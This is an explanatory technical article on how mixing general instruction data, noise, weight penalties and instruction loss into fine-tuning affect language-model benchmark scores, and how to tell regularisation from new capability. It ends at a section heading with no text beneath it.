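# Why fine-tuning on general instruction data can raise benchmark scores, and how to tell regularisation from real capability

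## A higher score after fine-tuning and what can cause it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after its initial training, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of examples. It often raises the model's scores on benchmarks, the fixed test sets researchers use to compare models. Some gains are easy to explain, such as when a model gets better at chemistry questions after training on them. Gains are harder to interpret when the training data are general instructions (requests for summaries, recipes, explanations or short programs) with responses, and contain little of what the benchmark tests. If a team adds such data to a fine-tune and the score rises, the model may be more capable. It may also be writing its answers in a form the scorer accepts, or the fine-tuning may have damaged it less than it would have without the added data.

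### From pretraining to instruction data

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting base model is trained to continue text rather than to answer questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked the base model LLaMA-13B for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life, and got three variations on "increasing the money supply".

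Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction exercise but runs it on pairs of an instruction and a response, and normally counts errors on the response alone. For a response of n tokens c₁ to cₙ, the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

L = −(1/n) Σⱼ log P(cⱼ | instruction, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁)

This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the response. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives every token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, writes the loss as a sum. Here it is divided by n so that long and short responses can be compared.

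Shi's thesis also includes a typical training item. The instruction is to find how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The response shows that the cans hold six balls and that adding the original five makes 11. General instruction data are collections of such instruction-response pairs on many subjects, and they vary in size. Among those in Shi's experiments, Stanford Alpaca has 52,002 examples and LIMA has 1,030. Target data are examples of the specific task or domain that a fine-tune is meant to teach.

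The idea that broad instruction data improve a model in general goes back to two 2021 papers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on more than 60 language datasets rewritten as instructions, each time leaving out every dataset of the type under test. Their model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw solved examples in the prompt, though FLAN used the prompt wording that did best on a development set. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* followed a similar plan with an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, which matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types absent from its fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues concluded that their model had learned to follow instructions, and a control supported this, since training on the same datasets without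 the written instructions gave substantially worse results. Their other findings fit less well with general learning. Instruction tuning lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on unseen task types, and it helped on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, most of them phrased as sentences to complete. The T0 team, which did see gains in a 3-billion-parameter model, chose to "remain agnostic" about why prompts help.

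### Four benchmarks and how they are scored

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The evaluator takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, and reports the percentage correct, which would average 25% with random guessing.

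*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Only the final number is scored, but the form of the answer still affects the result. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when fine-tuned to show its working and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the number.

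IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 541 prompts covering 25 kinds of instruction. Evaluators measure accuracy per prompt and per instruction, each under a strict and a loose check, and commonly report the average of the four figures. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 marks every answer out of 10, and the score is the mean of the 160 marks.

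Fine-tuning can raise one benchmark score and barely change another. Zheng and colleagues trained the base model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 while MMLU rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. With a training set about 77 times larger, MT-Bench was almost the same, at 6.00, but MMLU reached 47.1. They concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 prefers. This is close to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that instruction tuning mostly teaches style and format. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on carefully selected subsets improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full, unselected data gave better results on IFEval.

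### Higher than what?

In a hypothetical case, a base model scores 40 on a medical exam. Fine-tuning it on medical questions alone raises the score to 46, general instruction data alone raises it to 44, and a mixture of the two raises it to 50. The mixture's gain is 10 points over the base model, 4 over the medical-only model and 6 over the general-only model, and each comparison measures a different effect.

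Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model measures the combined effect of everything that changed in fine-tuning. *UL2* (2022) reports that the base model behind T0 scored 27.5 on MMLU without solved examples, barely above guessing, while two versions of T0 scored 34.5 and 36.9. But T0's training had prepared it for prompts without examples and the base model's had not, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the rise came from knowledge and how much from familiarity with the format.

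The gain from fine-tuning also depends heavily on the starting model. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) fine-tuned each of ten base models on each of ten datasets of 1,000 examples. Some models improved with almost any dataset, while others hardly improved at all. Starting from an instruction-tuned model doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024), the base version of Llama2-13B did better than the instruction-tuned version after fine-tuning on English benchmark tasks. Results like this motivate "train-before-test" comparisons, in which every model gets the same training on the task before it is tested.

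Comparing a model fine-tuned on both general and target data with one fine-tuned on target data alone isolates what the general data added. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites from a fixed number of demonstrations. Mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5% over training on the demonstrations alone. Because the model was already instruction-tuned, it probably learned little from the general data about the form of a good answer, but that data may have kept the web training from eroding what the model already knew.

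Fine-tuning can cause overfitting (fitting quirks of the training examples at the expense of new ones) and forgetting. Regularisation can prevent both by restraining how closely a model fits its training examples or how far it moves from its starting point. We should therefore expect it mainly to give an improvement over a fine-tuning run that overfitted or forgot. It gives much less reason to expect an improvement over the starting model, because a model that is never fine-tuned avoids both problems but also gains nothing.

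Shi's results show that a fine-tuning method can look helpful or harmful depending on the baseline. The base model Llama-2-7B averaged 49.32 over 18 standard tasks, and ordinary fine-tuning on 2,996 instruction examples lowered the average to 46.58. When Shi computed the loss over the instructions as well as the responses, which Shi interprets as a form of regularisation, the average was 48.95. That is 2.37 points above ordinary fine-tuning but 0.37 points below the base model.

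The remaining baseline, the generic-data control, is the same starting model fine-tuned only on general instruction data. It shows how much of the gain would have come without any target data. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) mixed examples about moral values into general instruction data in different proportions, and the average on general tasks stayed between 70.8 and 71.2. The paper attributes the benefit on those tasks to instruction tuning itself and very little to the composition of the data. Someone who compared only one mixture with the starting model might have credited the moral-value examples with the whole rise.

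### Six possible causes

The explanations for a higher score fall under six headings, and several can operate in the same run.

- Regularisation: training fits the target examples less tightly or moves the model less far, so it does better on new examples. Cobbe and colleagues randomly blanked out 20% of the signals along certain paths in the network during training, a technique called dropout, and GSM8K scores improved significantly although dropout contains no arithmetic. (They first gave the model extra pretraining with dropout, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)
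- Answer format: the answers are better formed, complete or easier to score. IFEval's loose check ignores asterisks used for bold type and opening lines such as "Sure, here it is:". Under it, the share of prompts on which Google's PaLM 2 S followed every instruction rose from 43.07% to 46.95%, with exactly the same responses. A fine-tune that merely removed such trimmings could earn a similar gain under the strict check.
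- Task practice: the training data contain the benchmark's kind of task, though none of its test items. In *TinyGSM* (2023), fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K took its GSM8K accuracy from 44.6% to 68.2%.
- Leakage: test items, or facts that give away their answers, are in the training data. A GSM8K test question might turn up in an instruction collection with the names changed. Matching strings of text can miss such paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by near-duplicate search and by meaning as well as by exact wording.
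- New capability: the model solves problems that the starting model fails even with good prompts and many attempts. An example would be a problem that defeated the starting model in each of a hundred tries and that the fine-tuned model solves, along with fresh problems like it.
- Chance: another run of the same recipe would have scored differently. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Training adds its own variation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimated the spread for each benchmark by training ten models that differed only in their initial parameters and the order of the data.

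We can't tell from the label "general" why fine-tuning on a dataset raised a benchmark score. The word problem about Roger's tennis balls would pass for a GSM8K problem, and a dataset with a few thousand problems like it gives the model practice at that task.

New capability is the most demanding of the six, and a rise in ordinary accuracy is weak evidence for it, because accuracy can rise while the range of problems a model can solve shrinks. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the GSM8K training set. The share of test problems it solved with a single guess rose more or less steadily, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell.

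### Regularisation in the strict and the loose sense

Regularisation and new capability can occur together, because regularisation affects how much a model learns from its target examples. In small-scale experiments with 150-million-parameter models, Kotha and Liang mixed ordinary web text into fine-tuning on mathematics, code or instructions. Fine-tuning on target data alone would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to match the best mixtures' loss on unseen target text. So adding text that was mostly about other subjects improved the model's predictions in the target domain. Loss measurements can't show whether the model can also solve new problems, but nothing in the mechanism rules it out.

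Regularisation in the strict sense limits overfitting or drift, and it produces a worse fit to the training examples together with a better fit to new ones. Shi found this pattern with the loss over instructions. On the responses in LIMA, the training set, the mean loss was 1.45, against 1.37 for ordinary fine-tuning; on responses from a different instruction collection it was 1.17, against 1.32. Another strict regulariser adds a penalty that grows as the fine-tuned model's predictions diverge from the base model's. In Shi's LIMA fine-tune, a strong penalty prevented most of the damage but also most of the learning. The average on the 18 tasks was 49.26 with the penalty and fell to 48.79 without it. But the penalty cut the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, from 2.58% to 0.06%, close to the base model's 0.01%.

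People also use "regularisation" loosely, for any gain from data that seem unrelated to the task. This includes gains from learning to finish answers or from practice at multiple choice, which have nothing to do with overfitting. The generic-data control, which trains on general data alone, helps to tell the two senses apart. It has no target examples to overfit, so if the trained model beats the starting model on the target benchmark, the gain cannot come from limiting overfitting to those examples.

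## How regularisation raises a score without adding information

A small set of target examples is a noisy sample of the task, and a model that fits the examples closely also fits the noise. Regularisation limits how closely the model fits them, so it learns less of the noise but also less about the task. If the reduction in noise matters more, the model does better on new examples, even though the added instruction data contains nothing relevant to them.

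### General data as a pull toward the start

Suppose that a fraction p of the training examples comes from general data and the rest from target data. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the average loss is

L_mixed(θ) = (1 − p) L_target(θ) + p L_general(θ)

Where training averages the loss over tokens instead of examples, p is the general data's share of the tokens, which can be much larger than its share of the examples if the general responses are long. Dividing by 1 − p doesn't change which parameters give the lowest loss, and it leaves

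L_target(θ) + [p / (1 − p)] L_general(θ)

Mixing in a fraction p of general data amounts to ordinary training on the target data plus an extra term, the loss on the general data weighted by p/(1 − p). That weight is 0.11 when p is 0.1, 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9. If the starting model already has the lowest possible general loss, every move away from it raises the extra term, at first roughly in proportion to the square of the distance, so the general data act as a penalty on moving away.

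A model with a single parameter shows when such a penalty helps. Let the parameter start at 0, and let the best value for the target task be 1, so the true shift is 1. Training can't see this value. It sees only the value x that best fits the target examples, which is right on average but has variance v. If the target loss is (θ − x)² and the general loss is θ², the mixed loss is lowest where

(1 − p)(θ − x) + pθ = 0, which gives θ = (1 − p)x

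So the model moves only 1 − p of the way to x. On average it stops short of the true value by p, which adds p² to its expected squared error (the squared bias). In return, the noise in x reaches the model shrunk by a factor of 1 − p, and adds (1 − p)²v instead of v (the variance). The total is

expected squared error = p² + (1 − p)²v

| Mixing fraction p | Error with scarce target data (v = 1) | Error with ten times as much (v = 0.1) |
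|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.091 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.569 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

With scarce data, fine-tuning on the target examples alone leaves the error at 1, no better than not fine-tuning at all, while fine-tuning on an even mixture of target and general data halves it. All the information about the true value, which is 1, comes from the target examples, and training on the mixture uses that information more effectively. This is a real improvement on the target task, and a fair test on unseen examples would detect it.

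With ten times as much target data, the variance falls to 0.1 and the same even mixture nearly triples the error, from 0.1 to 0.275. The best fraction of general data is v/(1 + v), which falls from 0.5 to about 0.09 with the larger target set, where it lowers the error only from 0.1 to 0.091. A gain that comes from regularisation should therefore shrink as the target data grow, and a mixture with a large share of general data should eventually do harm. The bottom row of the table corresponds to the generic-data control. A model trained only on general data stays where it started, so the control shows no gain in this example.

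The same example covers forgetting. Suppose a second benchmark measures something the starting model already did perfectly, so that the best value for it is 0. The expected squared error on that benchmark is (1 − p)²(1 + v). With v = 1, this error is 0 for the starting model, 2 after training on target data alone, and 0.5 after training on an even mixture. A regularised model can beat both the starting model and the unmixed fine-tune on the target task, but on a benchmark of older abilities it can only lose less than the unmixed fine-tune does.

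### When the general data pull somewhere else

The argument assumes the starting model is already the best model for the general data. This is roughly true when the general data resemble what the model last trained on, as with the ordinary web text in Kotha and Liang's small-scale experiments, or when an instruction-tuned model is trained further on the same kind of instruction data.

The assumption fails when a base model is first trained on instruction data. The model has a high loss on these data because it has not learned to answer, so training on them changes it substantially. If the general data pull toward a value g instead of 0, the model ends at (1 − p)x + pg, and its expected squared error on the target task is p²(1 − g)² + (1 − p)²v. With g = 0.5, which is halfway to the target, general data alone cut the error from 1 to 0.25. With g = −0.5, they raise it to 2.25. Neither effect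 is regularisation, because the model has learned something from the general data that helps or hurts on the target task. What it learned may be as simple as stopping at the end of an answer.

When a base model is fine-tuned, instruction data can't act only as a penalty on moving away from that model. If it did, adding more of it would keep the model from learning to answer, as the strong penalty did in Shi's LIMA fine-tune.

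### Weight penalties and overadaptation

A more direct way to hold a model back is to penalise the distance between its weights w and the starting weights w₀, by minimising

L_target(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²

where a larger λ means a stronger pull. Ordinary weight decay, a standard setting in most training code, has the same form but pulls toward zero. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, pointed out that this is an odd choice for fine-tuning. Pretrained weights are usually far from zero, so the decay pulls the model away from what pretraining taught it. Their own method replaces a random share p of the weights with their pretrained values at each training step. For strongly convex losses (those with a single bowl-shaped minimum), they proved that the expected loss under this scheme is at least the ordinary loss plus a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. The penalty's strength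 grows with p/(1 − p), the same factor that appears when general data make up a share p of the mixture. They tried it on BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, using four small datasets on which fine-tuning was known to be unstable. Fewer runs collapsed to chance accuracy, and the average scores rose.

More recent work applies the idea to instruction tuning. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses "overadaptation" for fine-tuning that goes far enough to hurt performance even in the domain of the fine-tuning data. The evidence is that averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which undoes part of the training, improved performance.

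They explain this with a linear regression that has more parameters than examples. Pretraining fits a first task and fine-tuning fits a second, and the correct parameters for the two tasks share a common part but also differ. Their argument compares three models on the second task:

- The pretrained model has a large bias, because it knows nothing specific to the second task.
- A model that fits the fine-tuning examples exactly has little bias but a large variance, because it has also fitted their noise.
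- A model fitted by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained parameters, accepts some bias in exchange for less variance.

Under their conditions, the third model has the lowest error and the pretrained model the highest for any penalty strength between 0 and 2λ′, where λ′ = σ²/(nζ), σ² is the noise in the fine-tuning data, n is the number of examples and ζ measures how far the tasks differ. In the one-parameter example, the best weight on the general term, p/(1 − p), equals v, which likewise grows with the noise and falls as the number of examples rises. A strong pull is therefore right when the fine-tuning data are noisy, few, or close to what the model already does.

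Averaging is a second way to make the same trade. With one parameter, averaging with weight τ on the fine-tuned model and 1 − τ on the original is the same as mixing with p = 1 − τ. With many parameters the two methods differ, because the penalty mostly restrains movement in directions that the fine-tuning data determine poorly, while averaging shrinks movement in every direction equally. Hao and colleagues proved that averaging further reduces the error on the second task if the penalty is weaker than λ′. Nobody knows λ′ in practice, so averaging can make up for a penalty that was set too weak.

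A language model is not a linear regression, and the link between the two rests on an approximation that holds only while fine-tuning changes the weights very little. The experiments are therefore important. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions and responses, and scored them on MT-Bench:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
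|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty toward zero | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Penalty toward the starting weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty toward zero, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty toward the starting weights, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Every restrained model beat plain fine-tuning, and averaging helped in all six comparisons. Penalties and averaging add no text, so these gains can't come from extra training content. The gains also fit the team's finding that MT-Bench scores fell quickly when plain fine-tuning ran for more passes over the data.

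The details fit the theory less well, which concerns a pull toward the starting weights. On Llama and Qwen, a pull toward zero did better, and Hao and colleagues do not settle why. Five runs of the Llama recipe with a penalty toward zero and averaging scored between 5.84 and 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the other recipes vary as much, the gain of 0.28 over plain fine-tuning is much larger than the noise, but the step from 5.84 to 5.96 could be partly chance. The team also chose its settings by their loss on 600 conversations that GPT-4 wrote to resemble MT-Bench, and the restrained models had more settings to tune than the plain one.

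MT-Bench scores also depend on GPT-4's ratings, so part of the gain may come from style. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, provide a rough check. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices without changing the original weights, averaging raised the MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99 but barely changed the MMLU score, from 65.29 to 65.31.

### Noise in the embeddings

Among methods that add no information, random noise produced the most striking gain. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random numbers to the embeddings during fine-tuning but not at test time. They drew each number uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens in the example, d is the length of an embedding and α sets the strength. This scaling keeps the overall size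 of the noise the same for short and long examples.

"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" measured the effect of adding noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning with AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. (AlpacaEval 2.0 compares against GPT-4's answers instead, which is why its scores are much lower.) LLaMA-2-7B won 29.79% of comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca and 64.69% after fine-tuning with noise. On three other instruction datasets, the gain was between 7.5 and 9.3 points. Scores on MMLU and three other multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed.

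Some of the evidence points to regularisation. The model trained with noise had a clearly higher loss on its training set and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and its answers to training prompts shared less wording with the training responses. Jain and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning makes the model copy the dataset's length and phrasing, while noise leaves it freer to use what it learned in pretraining. This is plausible for Alpaca, whose responses average only 270 characters.

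But the noise also made the answers much longer. The average rose from 375 to 1,062 characters on the Alpaca fine-tune, and AlpacaEval's judges tend to prefer long answers. Jain and colleagues tested this with an Alpaca fine-tune of the older LLaMA-1:

| Model and prompt | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 32.36% | 375 |
| Ordinary fine-tune, kept from stopping before 250 tokens | 38.58% | 1,111 |
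| Ordinary fine-tune, asked for a long and comprehensive response | 48.01% | 621 |
| Fine-tune with noise | 61.99% | 1,058 |

They concluded that length alone can't explain the gain. The second row supports them, although a model forced to keep writing after it has finished will probably add padding. The third row complicates the picture, because a few words in the prompt recovered about half of the gain without any change in training. The ordinary fine-tune could therefore already write much better answers than it usually did. That half of the gain is elicitation, which the two win rates alone would not show.

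The size of the gain also depends on the judge. With ChatGPT as the judge instead of GPT-4, the two LLaMA-2 models scored 48.26% and 62.55%, so the gain dropped from 35 points to 14. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly, it gave the one trained with noise a win score of 92.8%. The researchers themselves also preferred that model's answers, but less strongly. They read 140 pairs of answers in random order and gave it a score of 74.6%, excluding ties. They had also picked the best of three noise levels by AlpacaEval score.

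Later tests of embedding noise found smaller gains. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) reports results on seven small instruction datasets. The AlpacaEval win rate rose on six, by 0.6 to 10.1 points, and fell on the seventh. The average on 18 standard tasks rose or fell by less than a point. Noise does seem to reduce overfitting, but most of the original 35-point gain probably arose because the training dataset had short answers and the judge rated long ones higher.

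### Loss on the instruction

Counting errors on the instruction as well as the response gives the model more text to predict, so the responses are a smaller part of what it has to fit. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, this raised the 18-task average on all seven small datasets, by 0.49 to 2.46 points. The average exceeded the base model's only with LIMA (49.60 against 49.32). On the other six datasets, the change recovered part of the score lost in fine-tuning, as the one-parameter example predicts for older abilities.

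The method also helped more when training examples were few and when responses were short compared with the instructions. Both findings are consistent with a regularisation effect, because a model can overfit more easily when it has less response text to learn from. Longer answers are a less likely explanation for the gains here than they were for embedding noise. In experiments with different amounts of data from the Tülu V2 collection, the models trained on instructions won more AlpacaEval comparisons, although their answers were about as long as the baseline's.

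The weight on the instruction can range from none to full. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tried ten weights with two models and three datasets. The weight had a statistically significant effect in the dataset whose responses were on average only 0.08 times as long as the prompts. They found no significant effect in the other two, where responses were several times longer than the prompts. Small weights kept the models trained on short responses closer to their starting weights, and large weights made them memorise fewer of the training responses, so small and large weights seemed to restrain the models in different ways.

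The best weight raised scores by less than two percentage points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and by about twenty on two tests in which a model judged long answers. Huerta-Enochian and Ko doubt that answer length explains the larger gains, because length did not rise as steadily as the scores and their judge favoured long answers less than the usual judge does.

Another explanation for the twenty-point gain on the long-answer tests is that the short-response dataset was made by reversing ordinary examples, so that the model read an answer and had to guess the instruction behind it. The prompts therefore contained the original long answers, and a loss on the prompt trained the model to write them. This was useful practice for the long-answer tests, so the gain is poor evidence for regularisation. The small gains on multiple choice are better evidence, because practice at writing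 long answers helps little there, but they come from a single random seed.

The same two researchers also compared their method with weight decay, dropout, a penalty on distance from the starting weights, and label smoothing (training the model to be slightly less certain of each token). When they rescaled each benchmark to the same range, their method was clearly ahead on LLaMA 2, scoring 0.894 against 0.837 for the next best. On the plain average of the benchmarks, all five methods scored between 0.537 and 0.541. The researchers prefer the rescaled score because a few benchmarks with large swings dominate the plain average. But rescaling also makes small differences look big, and the methods barely differ in absolute score.

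In a much larger follow-up, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) varied the weight on the response as well. They trained 525 models, using 35 combinations of weights for each of 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. The best combination beat ordinary instruction tuning by a relative 6.55% on average over five benchmarks. The gain was above 10% in six pairings and below 5% in the other nine.

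These figures overstate what a user should expect, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best weights on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain. The highest of 35 scores will usually beat any one score named in advance, even if the weights make no difference. If all 35 settings were equally good, there would still be about a 65% chance that the ordinary setting was never the best in any of the 15 pairings, a result they stress. Their winning setting for Mistral-7B on Tülu V2 put no weight on the instruction, so it differed from ordinary tuning only by a smaller multiplier on the loss, which at most makes the training steps smaller. It still scored a point higher (64.69 against 63.69). The gains above 10% are too large to attribute to chance in this way, but those of a point or so could easily be chance.

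They also trained base models on the instructions alone, with no weight on the responses, and IFEval scores usually rose. With the large and varied Tülu V2 dataset, so did scores on every other benchmark except AlpacaEval. The models weren't trained to produce responses, so the instructions must have taught them something useful, if only what questions and requests look like. Instruction loss therefore both regularises and adds information, unlike embedding noise or a weight penalty, and a gain from it doesn't show by itself which effect was responsible.

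### Scrambled instructions and random explanations

Adding noise to the words might help, as adding it to the embeddings can. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned four base models on about 123,000 examples after deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words in the instructions, but left the responses intact. On clean test questions, the models trained entirely on damaged instructions scored within about half a point of those trained on clean ones on MMLU, and within 0.6 points on GSM8K.

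The largest difference was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0 after clean training and 66.2 after fully damaged training. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the noise worked as a regulariser. The intermediate runs cast doubt on this, since the score was 66.0 with a quarter of the instructions damaged, 62.7 with half and 62.9 with three quarters. A real effect of the noise would probably not appear at a quarter, disappear at half and return at full damage. A simpler reading of the whole experiment is that the exact wording of the instructions hardly mattered, because the rest of each example made the task clear enough.

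Adding noise to the instructions did little to undo the harm from a poor fine-tune. Training the same Llama model on Dolly alone lowered MMLU from 65.8 to 64.2 and GSM8K from 55.8 to 50.0. Deleting common words such as "the" and "of" from the instructions raised the scores only to 64.6 and 50.5. No judge model scores these benchmarks, so a judge's bias towards long answers can't have hidden or inflated an effect.

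The experiment in *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the part of a gain due to regularisation from the part due to the content of the training data. The researchers trained the base model Mistral-7B to rate conversations for qualities such as how natural the replies sound. Some versions of the training data contained only ratings, and others included a written explanation with each rating. The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words of several kinds. They scored every model on the squared error of its ratings, so a model could not improve its score by writing more or by pleasing a judge.

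Their results for naturalness, averaged here over the seven test sets, form a clear order:

| Text that accompanied each rating in training | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words taken from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words taken from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 |
| The coherent explanation | 0.0124 |

Dictionary words carry no information about the conversations, yet they gave about a fifth of the improvement that coherent explanations gave. On three of the seven test sets, they did no better than ratings alone. Shah and colleagues compare the effect to training an image classifier on noisy pictures. Extra words may also help if the loss is averaged over all tokens, because the rating then becomes a small part of the loss and the model fits the ratings less tightly. That would still be regularisation,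 but a lower learning rate might achieve the same thing.

Words taken from the explanations gave just under half of the improvement, even in random order. These words carry some information, because a model that learns to expect words about tone or repetition has learned something about what the ratings measure. When the words came from explanations of the same rating, they also gave some indication of which words go with high and low marks, and the error fell a little further. The rest of the improvement required coherent sentences.

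The averages may overstate the value of coherence. Language models wrote the explanations, and the same models supplied the reference ratings for six of the seven test sets, so Mistral-7B may have learned from the coherent explanations how those particular models judge. On the seventh set, which human experts rated, the error was 0.0117 with coherent explanations, 0.0118 with shuffled words and 0.0175 with ratings alone. That set has only 500 conversations, too few to settle how much coherence helps.

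## Mixing general data into a fine-tune: how much, and from where

A team that adds general data to a fine-tune must choose how much to include, where to get it, when in training to use it, and how much extra computation to spend. The fraction of general data in the mix, p, largely determines the extra computation, because making the same number of passes over the target data takes 1/(1 − p) times as many training steps.

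| Mixing fraction p | Weight of the general loss, p/(1 − p) | Training steps, compared with target data alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 times |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 1 | 2 times |
| 75% | 3 | 4 times |
| 87.5% | 7 | 8 times |

### Small fractions and forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured what happens in the top two rows. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned each on text from 12 domains, including scientific papers, Enron emails, program code and Wikipedia. For each domain, they used five amounts of target text between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and mixed in pretraining text at 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5% of the total, which made 1,500 runs across all combinations. For each run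 they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out target text, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text.

One formula fits the results closely:

L_pt = L⁰_pt + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

- L_pt is the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning and L⁰_pt the loss before it, so the other two terms are the forgetting.
- D is the number of distinct target tokens. More target text means more forgetting, because the model trains for longer before it overfits and drifts further in that time.
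- N is the number of parameters. Larger models forget less.
- 1 + Bp is the effect of mixing. A fraction p of pretraining text reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Bp would.
- E, about 0.05 or 0.06, is a rise that remains even if all the training text comes from the pretraining set. Pretraining ends with a very small learning rate, and further training at a higher one undoes part of the benefit.
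- A, B, α, β and E are constants, fitted separately for each domain.

For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so mixing in 1% of pretraining text works like making the model 6.4 times larger and divides the middle term by about four. With 30 million target tokens, the term falls from 0.62 to 0.16 for the smallest model and from 0.05 to 0.01 for the largest. The same 1% divides the term by 28 for a set of mathematics exercises, which look very different from web text, but only by two for Wikipedia.

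Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing in 1% general data is enough to prevent forgetting, but their formula predicts that it removes between half and nearly all of the avoidable forgetting. The formula is also less reliable for small effects than for large ones. Its average error is 0.49% of the loss, or 0.015 at a loss of 3, which is more than the 0.01 of forgetting it predicts for the largest model.

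It may seem odd that so little text does so much, since in the one-parameter example a mixing fraction of 1% shortens the model's movement by only 1%. A real model has many parameters, and the target task depends on some far more than on others. Let the target loss for one parameter be h(θ − x)² and the general loss θ². The mixed loss is then lowest at

θ = (1 − p)h x / [(1 − p)h + p]

With a mixing fraction of 1%, a parameter that matters for the target task (h = 1) moves 99% of the way to x, while one that hardly matters (h = 0.001) moves only 9% of the way. A little general data can thus cancel most of the drift that the target task doesn't need, with little effect on the changes it does need. Bethune and colleagues instead attribute the result to a share of the model's capacity that goes to the pretraining text and is B times as effective there. Their measurements don't show which explanation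 is right.

A small amount of replay text can be enough, but it has to be varied. In one run with 1% replay, the model had seen about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text when it reached its best target loss. When the supply of pretraining text was limited and the target set was large, training repeated the few replay tokens many times, and the model overfitted them and forgot more.

All of these figures are losses on text, and the general data were the pretraining data. People who fine-tune an instruction-tuned model usually also want to preserve its ability to follow instructions, and Bethune and colleagues did not test whether mixing in 1% instruction data would do that.

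### Large fractions and the target task

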